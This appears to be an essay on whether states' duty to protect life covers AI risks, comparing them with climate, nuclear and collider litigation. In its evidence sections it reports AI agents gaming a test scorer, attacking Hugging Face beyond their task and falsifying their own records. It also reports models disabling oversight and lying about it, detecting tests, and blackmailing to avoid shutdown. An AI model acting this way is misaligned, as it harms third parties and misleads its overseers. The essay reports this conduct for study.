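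The government's better evidence is about what people can do in a laboratory. An attacker still needs equipment and regulated materials, and has to carry out complex procedures. Researchers measure the difference AI makes with "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Bengio and colleagues describe one recent study in which models without the relevant safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found no effect, or small effects that were generally not statistically significant.

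A randomised trial that put novices to work in a biology laboratory also found no significant effect. This is the most useful single result for a government because the trial tested practical work rather than answers to questions. However, it used models from mid-2025, and a non-significant result does not prove that the effect is zero. The trial also provides little evidence about attackers who already have scientific training, and experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps such attackers or novices.

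Evidence on pathogens is also hard to gather. Researchers who study weapons development risk breaking national security laws or treaties, and much of the relevant data is classified. A government may therefore know more than any claimant can prove. But a government would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to look at specialised biological AI tools, since a survey of 375 of them found that only 3% had any safeguards.

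### What the evidence shows about cyberattacks

In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion. But Bengio and colleagues also wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, and that AI agents could not reliably complete long sequences of steps. Their evidence stops before December 2025.

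That part of their assessment was soon out of date. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High, and restricted its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Later that month AISI reported its tests of a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs.

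In a claim against the United Kingdom, AISI's result would be close to the best possible evidence of knowledge, because a government body ran the test. The evidence is weaker because the attacks were simulated and the safeguards were off. The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, however, involved a real company.

### The breach of Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files posted by the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

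On 8 July OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software using a specified vulnerability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some were given vulnerabilities that could not be exploited, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used.

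Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the code that would prove success. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the code improperly. Hundreds of them therefore worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and one handed out assignments to the others. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, and METR thinks they did this mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also learned to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

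Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* that OpenAI later said the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full access to one. Katanich adds that Anthropic, Meta and others have reported similar incidents.

METR's investigation had limits that a government's lawyers would bring up. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable.

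None of this casts much doubt on the central facts, but it is harder to say what they prove about a risk to life. The agents had been told to hack something, they attacked to get a better test score, and nobody died. A court could reasonably decline to infer that similar agents will cut power to a hospital. But it could no longer accept that an AI agent attacking outsiders without being told to is only a theoretical risk. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

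### Loss of control and the experts who doubt it

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The July attack did not meet that definition, since it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. A government's main defence would be the report's finding that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control.

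The claimant would cite the experiments in the same chapter. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. Leading models often detect that they are being tested, so tests may not show how they would behave in actual use. AISI also tested whether models could copy themselves to new computers. In its 2025 results, they did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at other steps. These are early signs of relevant abilities, seen mostly in artificial settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

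Some experts consider human extinction from AI plausible. Others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time. The Hugging Face attack counts against relying on monitoring, because the agents organised themselves for days on a system that OpenAI ran, but it does little to show that AI will acquire the abilities needed to cause extinction.

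Forecasts do not establish that states know of the risk either. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in 2026, their median date for AGI, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* quotes an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than "10 per cent within the next decade". Both figures are judgments. A median date of 2050 weakens the case that the danger is immediate, but it allows a substantial chance that AGI comes much sooner. The employee's estimate shows that someone close to the technology is alarmed, but a court would want to know how he arrived at it.

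Developers have rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, as low in their current models. A government could cite these ratings to argue that it had no reason to be more worried than the companies. The ratings would help its case much more if someone independent had confirmed them. They also describe existing models, but the claim concerns later ones.

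Some official bodies treat loss of control as a subject for research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists assessing this risk among its priorities. A state that publishes such a list takes the possibility seriously, but also acknowledges that more research is needed to assess it.

### The High Commissioner's warning

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concerns that "advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity" (Türk, 2026, *HRC 63*). He called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety, for independent verification, and for countries that host or supply AI developers to agree on red lines. His examples of AI that is "too powerful" were systems that escape their testing environment or blackmail developers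 to avoid being switched off.

The speech offered little evidence. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reports that he did not elaborate on the risks, though a spokeswoman mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and the Hugging Face attack. His emphasis had also changed within months. In February, he had named inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human rights risk from AI, according to the key points of his message in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (Sharma, 2026). The July attack is an obvious reason for the change, though a government could call him inconsistent.

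A week after the speech, Türk wrote to states and AI developers. The letter may matter more in court than the speech because it put governments on notice directly. Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek news report, describes warnings that failures of autonomous AI could leave whole populations without drinking water or heating, and that AI is weakening the safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. These warnings resemble the hospital and pathogen cases. Türk also wrote that self-regulation by companies was an urgent first step but not enough.

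Türk's letter mainly gives officials a warning, whereas the experts' report in *Öneryıldız* also gave them the evidence for it. The Human Rights Council cannot bind states, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out, and Türk is not a scientific authority. The UN's own scientific panel has reported, in preliminary form, that AI capabilities are outpacing the understanding needed to govern them. But its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so a court should not treat the panel and that report as wholly independent sources.

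In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), former presidents and prime ministers, Nobel laureates and AI leaders called the gap in governance a growing crisis. Appeals like this make it harder for a state to claim that it didn't know of the risk, but they give a court little evidence about whether the danger is real.

### What a court would probably find in each case

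In the hospital case, a court would probably find that states with access to the published evidence now know that AI agents can carry out serious cyberattacks, including attacks nobody requested. That finding would have been harder to make before July 2026. A government could still dispute how likely an agent is to breach a power grid's defences, and whether backup generators would also fail. General knowledge that agents can carry out such attacks should be enough for the framework duty, but not for the operational duty.

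In the pathogen case, the dispute is about how much an AI model's advice adds to what an attacker could do without it. The laboratory trial supports a government's argument that it adds little, at least for novices using older models. A court would probably find that since 2025 states ought to have known of credible concerns, because the developers had published them. But it would go too far to say that states know AI has made a mass-casualty attack likely.

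Loss of control is different, because states can still dispute whether and when a system will be able to escape human control for good. They know that the concern exists, and those that took part in the International AI Safety Report know the arguments for it. They also ought to know that models can recognise tests, and that agents have evaded their restrictions and coordinated with one another. On the present evidence, a court could find that a state knew of serious warnings, but probably not that it knew of a real risk to life.

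The finding could also differ from state to state. The United Kingdom tests frontier models itself and helped produce the main scientific report, so it would find it hardest to argue that it did not know of the risk. A small state with no AI developers and no testing institute might know only what others have published and what Türk wrote in his letter.

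## Can the European Court's climate standard be applied to AI?

A claimant who proves that a state knew of a danger still has to say what the state should have done about it. The cases on waste tips and reservoirs give little help when the danger is worldwide and many countries contribute to it. The fullest guidance is in the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber judgment in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (9 April 2024). *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) describes this as the first time the Court found a violation because a state had done too little to limit climate change. A claimant could argue that the same standard applies to a state that has done too little about AI.

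### What Switzerland had failed to do

KlimaSeniorinnen ("Senior Women for Climate Protection") is an association of more than 2,000 women with an average age of 73, and heatwaves are particularly dangerous for older people. In 2016 the association and four of its members asked the Swiss authorities to cut emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020, and 50% by 2030. The authorities refused, and two Swiss courts dismissed the case without examining its merits.

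The four women's complaints failed in Strasbourg because the Court did not think climate change affected any of them severely enough, but it let the association sue on its members' behalf. By sixteen votes to one, the Court held that Switzerland had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life. It also unanimously found that Switzerland had violated Article 6, which includes the right of access to a court.

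The Article 8 violation concerned gaps in Swiss law. Switzerland had aimed to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, although its government had found in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut 25 to 40%. It cut them by about 11%. In 2021 voters rejected a law with new targets. Parliament then set targets up to 2024, and a later Climate Act set them from 2031, so there were none for 2025 to 2030. The Climate Act also left the government to propose concrete measures "in good time". Switzerland had never calculated a carbon budget, the total it could still emit while keeping to its share of a temperature limit. The Court doubted that climate regulation could be effective unless the state put a figure on national emissions in some way.

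The European Court of Human Rights, applying Article 6, criticised the Swiss courts for saying that there was still time to keep warming below the critical limit without sufficiently examining the scientific evidence. It added that where future harm is real and highly probable unless the state acts, the fact that the harm is not strictly imminent should not by itself keep a claimant out of court. This is stricter on governments than the Human Rights Committee's approach to the Pacific islands, which counted the remaining years in governments' favour. But nobody can show that a loss of control over AI is highly probable. Article 6 also gives no right to make a parliament legislate, so it would be of little use against a state with no AI law to enforce.

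### The right-to-life claim the Court left open

The Court did not rule on the merits of the right-to-life claim, although some summaries wrongly state that it rejected the claim on that basis. It declared the four women's complaints under Article 2 inadmissible, for the same reason as their complaints under Article 8. It thought it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failings could threaten life seriously enough for Article 2 to apply to the association's complaint, but decided it did not need to answer that question and examined the complaint under Article 8 alone.

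The judgment explains when Article 2 would apply. Scientific studies had linked heatwaves to tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000, so the Court placed climate change among activities that can by their nature endanger life. A claimant must still show a "real and imminent" risk, a threshold the Court later applied to the waste in Campania. But the Court said it must interpret that threshold in light of the grave risk that the effects of climate change will become inevitable and irreversible. If an individual qualifies as a victim, a serious risk of a significant fall in life expectancy ought to be enough for Article 2 to apply.

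A claimant worried about loss of control over AI would rely heavily on the word "irreversible" in the Court's climate standard. But the Court still required the threat to be close in time, and it had mortality figures of a kind nobody can supply for AI.

The choice of Article 8 over Article 2 may matter less than it seems. The Court said that the principles under the two articles are very largely similar, and that together they provided a useful basis for its approach to climate change. It is reasonable to infer that the same standard would govern a climate claim under Article 2, once that article applied.

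### A narrow margin on aims and a wide one on means

The Court usually gives states a wide margin of appreciation in environmental cases. In KlimaSeniorinnen, it narrowed that margin on whether states commit to fighting climate change and what aims they set, but kept it wide on their choice of means, such as carbon taxes or building standards. The Court justified the narrower margin by the gravity of the threat, the general consensus about what was at stake, and states' existing commitments to carbon neutrality.

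To decide whether a state has stayed within its margin, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities have had due regard to the need to:

1. set a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions that remain until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
2. set intermediate targets and pathways that could in principle achieve the overall goal;
3. provide evidence of whether they are meeting the targets;
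4. keep the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence;
5. act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent manner, when they make and apply the law.

The Court assesses these points as a whole, so one shortcoming is not necessarily a violation. States must also take adaptation measures against the most severe or imminent effects of climate change, give the public access to relevant information, and have procedures for taking people's views into account.

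The distinction between aims and means would help a claimant in an AI case. A government can usually defend weak regulation by arguing that the Convention lets it choose its own policy. Under the climate standard, it could still choose between licences and liability rules, but it would have to set an aim.

### The "drop in the ocean" argument

Switzerland emits too little to change the climate on its own, and the government argued that this limited its responsibility. The Court replied that each state is responsible for its own share, whatever other states do. It applied its usual test of causation, which requires only a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation*, a study of the Court's environmental case law, calls this use of the test highly novel, because Swiss compliance alone could not materially change the applicants' circumstances.

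Claimants in AI cases may need less help from the Court on this point. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and a country that hosts such a company can directly reduce the danger from it. Requiring the company to test a model before release could have a real prospect of preventing a pathogen attack. A country with no such company is closer to Switzerland's position, because it controls only how people within its borders use the models.

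The AI version of the "drop in the ocean" argument is that a foreign competitor will build the dangerous system anyway. The Court has said that a state should not evade its responsibility by pointing to others. But it relied partly on the climate treaties, which give states common but differentiated responsibilities, and no AI treaty divides responsibility in this way. A government could also argue, with some force, that strict rules would only move the work to a country with weaker ones. Swiss emissions cuts would keep some of their benefit even if emissions rose abroad, whereas a single uncontrolled AI system built abroad might cause the whole catastrophe.

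### Judge Eicke's dissent

Judge Tim Eicke cast the only vote against the finding on Article 8. According to Wewerinke-Singh's summary of his opinion, he thought the majority had engaged in "judicial legislation" by creating obligations with no basis in the Convention's text or the states' intentions. He thought the majority had in effect invented a right to a healthy environment and a duty to mitigate climate change, and that elected bodies should set climate policy, not an international court.

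Wewerinke-Singh replies that the Court showed restraint by not dictating an emissions target. That is a fair answer for climate change, where Switzerland had accepted a goal and the Court could ask whether its laws were capable of reaching it. The answer is much weaker for AI, because if a state has accepted no goal, the judges would have to choose one, and Eicke's objection would be hard to answer.

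### What AI has in place of the climate consensus

Before turning to the law, the Court took it as established that human activity is changing the climate, that this seriously threatens human rights, that states know this and can act, that the risks are lower if warming stays within 1.5°C, and that current efforts are not enough. Neither Switzerland nor the other governments taking part had challenged the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.

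A court could accept that states know of serious warnings about AI and can act on them, but it could not treat the danger of losing control as undisputed. No one has yet identified an equivalent of 1.5°C for AI, a level of development beyond which the risk becomes much greater.

It is hard to find an equivalent of the carbon budget for AI. Scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide will cause a given rise in temperature, so governments can work out how much more their countries can emit. The most easily measured quantity in AI is the computation used in training, which the EU's AI Act uses to decide which models need closer supervision. But nobody knows how much computation would make a model capable of mass killing, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given capability. A court therefore could not derive a cap on computation from the evidence, though a cap might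 still be sensible policy.

Limits on what models can do are a better substitute. A state could, for example, forbid the release of any model that raises novices' success at certain laboratory tasks above a set level. Evaluators could measure this, though imperfectly. Measuring how close a system is to escaping control is much harder, particularly because models can often distinguish tests from real use.

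Climate harm is also cumulative. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the problem, so each year of delay increases the harm even if the worst effects are decades away. With AI, one release or training run might cause all the harm, while safe ones would contribute nothing to it. The argument from accumulation works best for models that anyone can download, because each release permanently adds to what attackers can use.

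The Court was also concerned that delay would place a disproportionate burden on future generations, who have no say in today's decisions. Human extinction would prevent those generations from existing, but people who will never live are hard to describe as bearing a burden. A claimant would do better to argue that later generations could not undo a decision to build an uncontrollable system. However, if the catastrophe is only a few years away, most of its victims are alive now and many can vote, which weakens the case for judges to speak for people excluded from politics.

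These differences matter because the Court presented its standard as "tailored" to climate change. In *Cannavacciuolo* it refused to extend the special rule on associations to waste dumping, which suggests that it will be cautious about other extensions. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* identifies four limits that the Court should respect even in climate cases if it wants to remain consistent with its earlier decisions:

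- the harm must be severe, specific to the victims and close in time;
- the Court cannot adopt a strong version of the precautionary principle;
- a state is not to blame for missing a target if it took appropriate measures and the failure was not its own;
- the Court should interpret states' substantive duties narrowly.

The first two would probably defeat a claim about losing control of a future system. The pathogen case could survive them if there were good evidence about a model already in use.

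### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Paris Agreement gave the Court a goal that states had accepted. The nearest European counterpart for AI is a framework convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. It is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026, and the EU is not a Council of Europe member.

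In the meantime, the signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a binding treaty in form but for now serves mainly as a signal. The Court could still use it, since in *Öneryıldız* it cited a convention that was not in force. The greater difficulty is that the convention requires little.

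Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the convention imposes positive obligations on states to regulate private actors. Early drafts would have applied to companies directly, but the final text only obliges states to "address risks and impacts" from private activities. A state may do so by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary under the explanatory report. The EU has declared it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. Norway has also chosen to apply them to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

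Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects that exemptions for most private-sector activities will limit the convention's effectiveness. "Exemptions" is too strong a word if Stoyanova is right that states must address private risks in some way, though a state that can rely on voluntary measures has little need for an exemption.

Stoyanova also finds that the convention does not make existing human rights duties much more specific. The explanatory report describes the duty to protect human rights as an obligation of result. She objects that this can't be right if the result means preventing harm, because a breach depends on knowledge, causation and reasonableness. The convention does require measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks according to their severity and probability, with testing before first use "where appropriate". States must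 assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses but do not have to impose one. Stoyanova sees the convention's principles as a guide for developing human rights law. A court could use them in that way, but they do not set a target for it to apply.

The convention is weakest on loss of control because it generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is more helpful to the claimant in the pathogen case. It requires states to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on their territory. It doesn't mention AI, but it establishes a common aim that a court could rely on to justify a narrower margin of appreciation.

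The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, supported this way of reading treaties together in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that states must take measures to protect the climate system to guarantee human rights, and that these may include regulating private actors. It also said that states should take their climate obligations into account when they apply human rights law, and vice versa. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment. It helps a claimant argue that a court should read the right to life alongside the AI convention, but it cannot supply a goal that the convention lacks.

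### The Court's criteria as requirements for an AI law

The table adapts the climate criteria to a national framework for frontier AI. The adaptation is an inference, and no court has adopted it.

| Climate requirement | AI equivalent | Could a court judge it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable and quantified emissions | Binding limits on dangerous capabilities, with a date from which developers must respect them | It could see whether limits exist. It could partly judge their strictness for pathogens and cyberattacks, but not for loss of control |
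| Intermediate targets and pathways | Safeguards that developers must have in place before each higher level of capability | Partly for pathogens and cyberattacks; hardly for loss of control |
| Evidence of compliance | Test results, inspection reports and incident records | Yes |
| Targets kept up to date | Review of the limits at fixed intervals and after serious incidents | Yes |
| Timely and consistent action | Rules in force before the models they cover, without gaps | Yes, if the state has set deadlines; otherwise only in clear cases |
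| Adaptation | Backup power for hospitals, disease surveillance, emergency plans | Yes, except for loss of control |
| Public information and participation | Access to risk assessments and a chance to comment on proposed rules | Yes |

The EU's system would do reasonably well on evidence and updating if the authorities use their powers. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will help them evaluate the risks. The AI Act is weaker on the first requirement because it makes developers reduce systemic risk but does not specify how much may remain.

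Suppose a country outside the EU hosts a frontier developer. The country's law forbids releasing models that give novices substantial help with pathogens, and a regulator tests each model and publishes the results. Nobody has revised the tests since 2025. The law does not cover models that the company uses only internally, though the government has promised rules on them "in good time".

A court could easily criticise the outdated tests. Switzerland had committed itself to carbon neutrality by 2050 but left 2025 to 2030 out of its plan. The imaginary country's missing rules on internal use look similar, but it has set no goal for internal use, so the claimant would have to show that the country's aims were too narrow. She would need the court to apply the reduced margin of appreciation, which rests on a consensus that does not yet exist for loss of control.

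If the country had no AI law, the claimant could point to failures on most of the requirements a court can judge. She would hardly need the climate ruling for this, because *Öneryıldız* and *Brincat* already require a working framework for dangerous activities. The ruling would help her most on pathogens, where the government would struggle to argue that it was free to reject the aim of preventing mass death from a biological weapon.

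## What happened when nuclear weapons, radiation and a particle collider were challenged?

Claimants in climate cases can point to deaths that have already happened. People who challenged missiles, reactors and a particle collider feared a disaster that had not happened and perhaps never would, which puts them closer to someone who fears an uncontrollable AI system. Nearly all of these challengers lost, but some of the reasons they lost apply to AI much better than others.

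### Missiles at Woensdrecht and tests at Mururoa

In 1984 the Netherlands agreed to station 48 nuclear-armed cruise missiles near Woensdrecht if arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union failed. In *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993), 6,588 Dutch citizens argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that the base made them a target. They calculated that fallout from one such missile would kill 55% of the people in an area of 120 square kilometres. Builders finished the base in November 1987, but a month later the two countries signed a disarmament treaty and the missiles never arrived.

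The Dutch government called the complaint an *actio popularis*, a claim brought in the general interest. The UN Human Rights Committee disagreed, since any number of people may complain if each is a victim. But a victim must show that the state has already harmed her enjoyment of the right, or that such harm is imminent. Neither the preparations at Woensdrecht nor the other nuclear weapons in the country met that test. The Committee added that its complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about disarmament. In *E.C.W. v. the Netherlands*, it referred back to this decision when a protester claimed that Dutch military strategy made his conviction unlawful.

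On this reasoning, a claimant on AI is not disqualified because millions of people share the danger, but she must show more than the size of the danger to count as a victim. The Committee rejected the complaint about nuclear weapons even though it had declared in 1984 that they were among the greatest threats to the right to life, a statement it quoted in its decision. A court or committee could likewise acknowledge official warnings about AI and still reject a claim.

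In the second complaint, *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), residents of Tahiti challenged French nuclear tests before the UN Human Rights Committee. President Chirac had announced in June 1995 that France would test underground on the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa, and it carried out six tests, starting that September. The residents feared cancer and contaminated fish, and argued that the explosions would crack the atolls further and make a catastrophic accident more likely. They wanted France to wait until an independent international commission had found the tests safe, but the Committee twice declined to request a halt.

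France replied that it had let several scientific missions visit the site, and that caesium levels in French Polynesia were a third of those in France itself. The Committee decided that the residents had not substantiated a real threat to their lives. It noted that the claim about a catastrophic accident was "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and that it could not establish whether the claim was correct.

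That remark is probably the most damaging precedent for a complaint about losing control of AI, because experts also disagree about whether that danger exists. The Committee treated the experts' disagreement as a reason to end its inquiry, and did not ask whether France should have resolved it before testing. The Committee's later support for precaution in environmental matters, and the European Court's reasoning about toxic waste in Campania, give a claimant grounds to ask for a different approach today, though she would still have to qualify as a victim first.

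### A serviceman's daughter

In *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights heard a case brought by a woman whose father, a Royal Air Force catering assistant, had been present at four nuclear tests on Christmas Island in 1957 and 1958. She was born in 1966 and developed leukaemia at about age four. She complained that the state had neither warned her parents nor monitored her health.

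The Court held that Article 2 requires states to take appropriate steps to safeguard life, a principle it relied on in *Osman* a few months later. It then examined what the authorities knew between January 1966, when the United Kingdom accepted individual petitions, and October 1970, when doctors diagnosed her illness. Radiation readings taken on the island during the tests gave the authorities reason to be confident that her father had not received a dangerous dose.

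Nobody had measured the father's own dose, so the Court also considered what the authorities would have had to do if they had had reason for concern. They would have had to act only if it had appeared likely at the time that his exposure created a real risk to his daughter's health. The Court was not satisfied that a father's exposure could cause leukaemia in a child conceived later. An English judge had rejected that theory in 1993 after hearing more than thirty expert witnesses. The Court unanimously found no violation.

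A government could cite *L.C.B.* to argue that an unproven theory of how AI might cause deaths does not oblige it to act. The argument has some force, but the Court had no jurisdiction over the failure to measure the father's radiation exposure, partly because that failure dated from 1958. The Court therefore never decided whether a state may benefit from a lack of evidence when it chose not to collect the data.

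That question mattered because officials knew harm could take years to appear. A dissenting opinion in a companion case about access to exposure records, also at the European Court of Human Rights, quotes a safety note from March 1958 that called the danger "insidious" for this reason.

### The power station at Mühleberg

In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), ten people living within five kilometres of a Swiss nuclear power station took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. The station's operator had applied for an indefinite licence and a 10% increase in production. More than 28,000 people objected, and the applicants submitted expert opinions to support their claim that the station had serious construction defects that could not be repaired. The Swiss government dismissed the objections and extended the licence to the end of 2002, a decision that no court could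 review.

In Strasbourg, the applicants relied on the right of access to a court under Article 6, so the judgment is not a ruling on the right to life. The Court accepted that they were victims, that Swiss law protected their physical integrity and that the dispute was genuine. It also held that complex technical data do not in themselves keep a case out of court, which helps anyone who wants judges to review an AI safety decision.

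The applicants lost by twelve votes to eight because they had not proved that the station exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, "above all", imminent. The Court held that the link between the licence and their rights was therefore too remote for Article 6 to apply. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Court used the same test in *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland*, another case about a Swiss nuclear plant.

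Judge Pettiti, joined by six colleagues, objected that the majority had required residents to prove the danger when they were asking for a chance to prove it. He asked whether they had to be "irradiated before being entitled to exercise a remedy". The authorities had given iodine tablets in advance only to those living nearest the station, which suggested that officials thought these residents faced a particular risk.

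His criticism is persuasive, and the Court has since moved some way towards it. In the Swiss climate case, it held that Article 6 can apply to harm that is not strictly imminent, if the harm is real and highly probable. That test might not have helped the residents of Mühleberg, because reactor accidents are rare. But it should be easier to meet for people living beside a particular facility with known defects than for a country's whole population.

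### Kalkar and the risk that remains

The German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) is more useful to a claimant, although the reactor's opponent lost. In 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast-breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. The administrative court hearing his appeal thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

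The Constitutional Court agreed that only the legislature could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy, because the decision had far-reaching effects on citizens and their fundamental rights. But it held that parliament had already decided this in the Atomic Energy Act, which also covered breeder reactors. It refused to second-guess the political judgment, since nobody could yet know whether the technology would be useful or harmful and the law gave judges no criteria for deciding.

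However, the Court held that where there is reasonable doubt about whether a danger will arise, every organ of the state must make every effort to recognise it in time and counter it. If new developments call an earlier decision into question, the legislature may have to reconsider it.

The Court also approved the Act's safety standard, which required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". Under this standard, the duty becomes stricter as scientists learn more, without a new statute. A standard based on generally recognised technical rules would lag behind the science, because most practitioners must agree on a rule before it counts as generally recognised. The Court called the Act's approach the dynamic protection of fundamental rights and thought that rigid rules would make people less safe.

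The Act still allowed a licence when there was a residual risk, meaning that nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The Court thought that a legislature required to eliminate every threat with certainty would have to ban most technology. Citizens must therefore bear the uncertainty that remains once science and technology have made damage practically impossible. The more serious the possible harm, the lower its acceptable probability.

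The *Osman* test lacks this sliding scale, which would suit a claim about catastrophic AI risk very well. A government could hardly call the danger from advanced AI residual in the German sense unless it could show that the best available knowledge practically rules out mass deaths. Current science does not support that assurance for models that may help make pathogens, and nobody knows how to give it for a future system.

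But in *Kalkar* the sliding scale came from a statute that required operators to have a licence. Without such a statute, the Court's deference to the political branches may leave a claimant with little more than a duty on the state to investigate and keep its policy under review. Political opposition also stopped the reactor itself. According to the German project history *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, builders finished it in 1985, but the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia opposed nuclear power and the reactor never received an operating licence. The project ended in March 1991.

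### The collider that might destroy the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smashes protons together at very high energies in a 27-kilometre ring under the border between France and Switzerland. Before it started up in 2008, a few critics claimed it could create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the planet.

CERN's 2008 safety assessment relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth at comparable or higher energies for billions of years. It estimated that these collisions had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's full research programmes on Earth alone. Critics replied that a black hole made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists answered with calculations about white dwarfs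 and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes and still exist.

Several courts refused to stop CERN's particle collider. In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an emergency order. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government, which had helped pay for the collider. A federal judge dismissed the case because American funding did not bring the collider under the environmental statute they relied on. In 2010 an appeals court held that Wagner's speculative fear of future harm did not give him standing, and that an American judgment would not stop CERN anyway.

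The German Constitutional Court gave the most useful reasons in February 2010, when it declined to accept a complaint from a woman who wanted Germany to act against the collider experiments. It held that she could not base her warning on a general mistrust of the laws of physics. To raise reasonable doubt about an advanced science, a complainant must make an adequately technical argument that engages with attempts to refute it. She had in effect argued that the experiments were dangerous because of the disasters she thought possible. The Court reasoned that if this were enough, anyone could stop any research by inventing a catastrophe. Even when the alleged harm is the destruction of the Earth, a complainant must set out at least a conceivable connection between the activity and the harm.

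Eric Johnson, an American law professor, was less comfortable leaving the physics to physicists. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he asked how a judge should decide a request to halt the collider if a case ever reached the merits. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't work here, because even a tiny probability of losing everyone on Earth can outweigh any benefit. Expert evidence is also a problem when few people outside the field can assess the arguments and many inside it have careers that depend on the machine. He noted that the arguments for the collider's safety had changed over the years as new theories undermined the earlier arguments.

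Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety assurance. Judges can ask whether the underlying theory is shaky, whether the scientific work may contain mistakes, whether those responsible have been careless or too trusting, and whether money, ambition or loyalty may have biased them. These are good questions, and a judge can answer them without mastering particle physics. But the answers only help a court decide how far to trust the assurance, which can be correct even if it is badly supported.

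### How the evidence on AI compares

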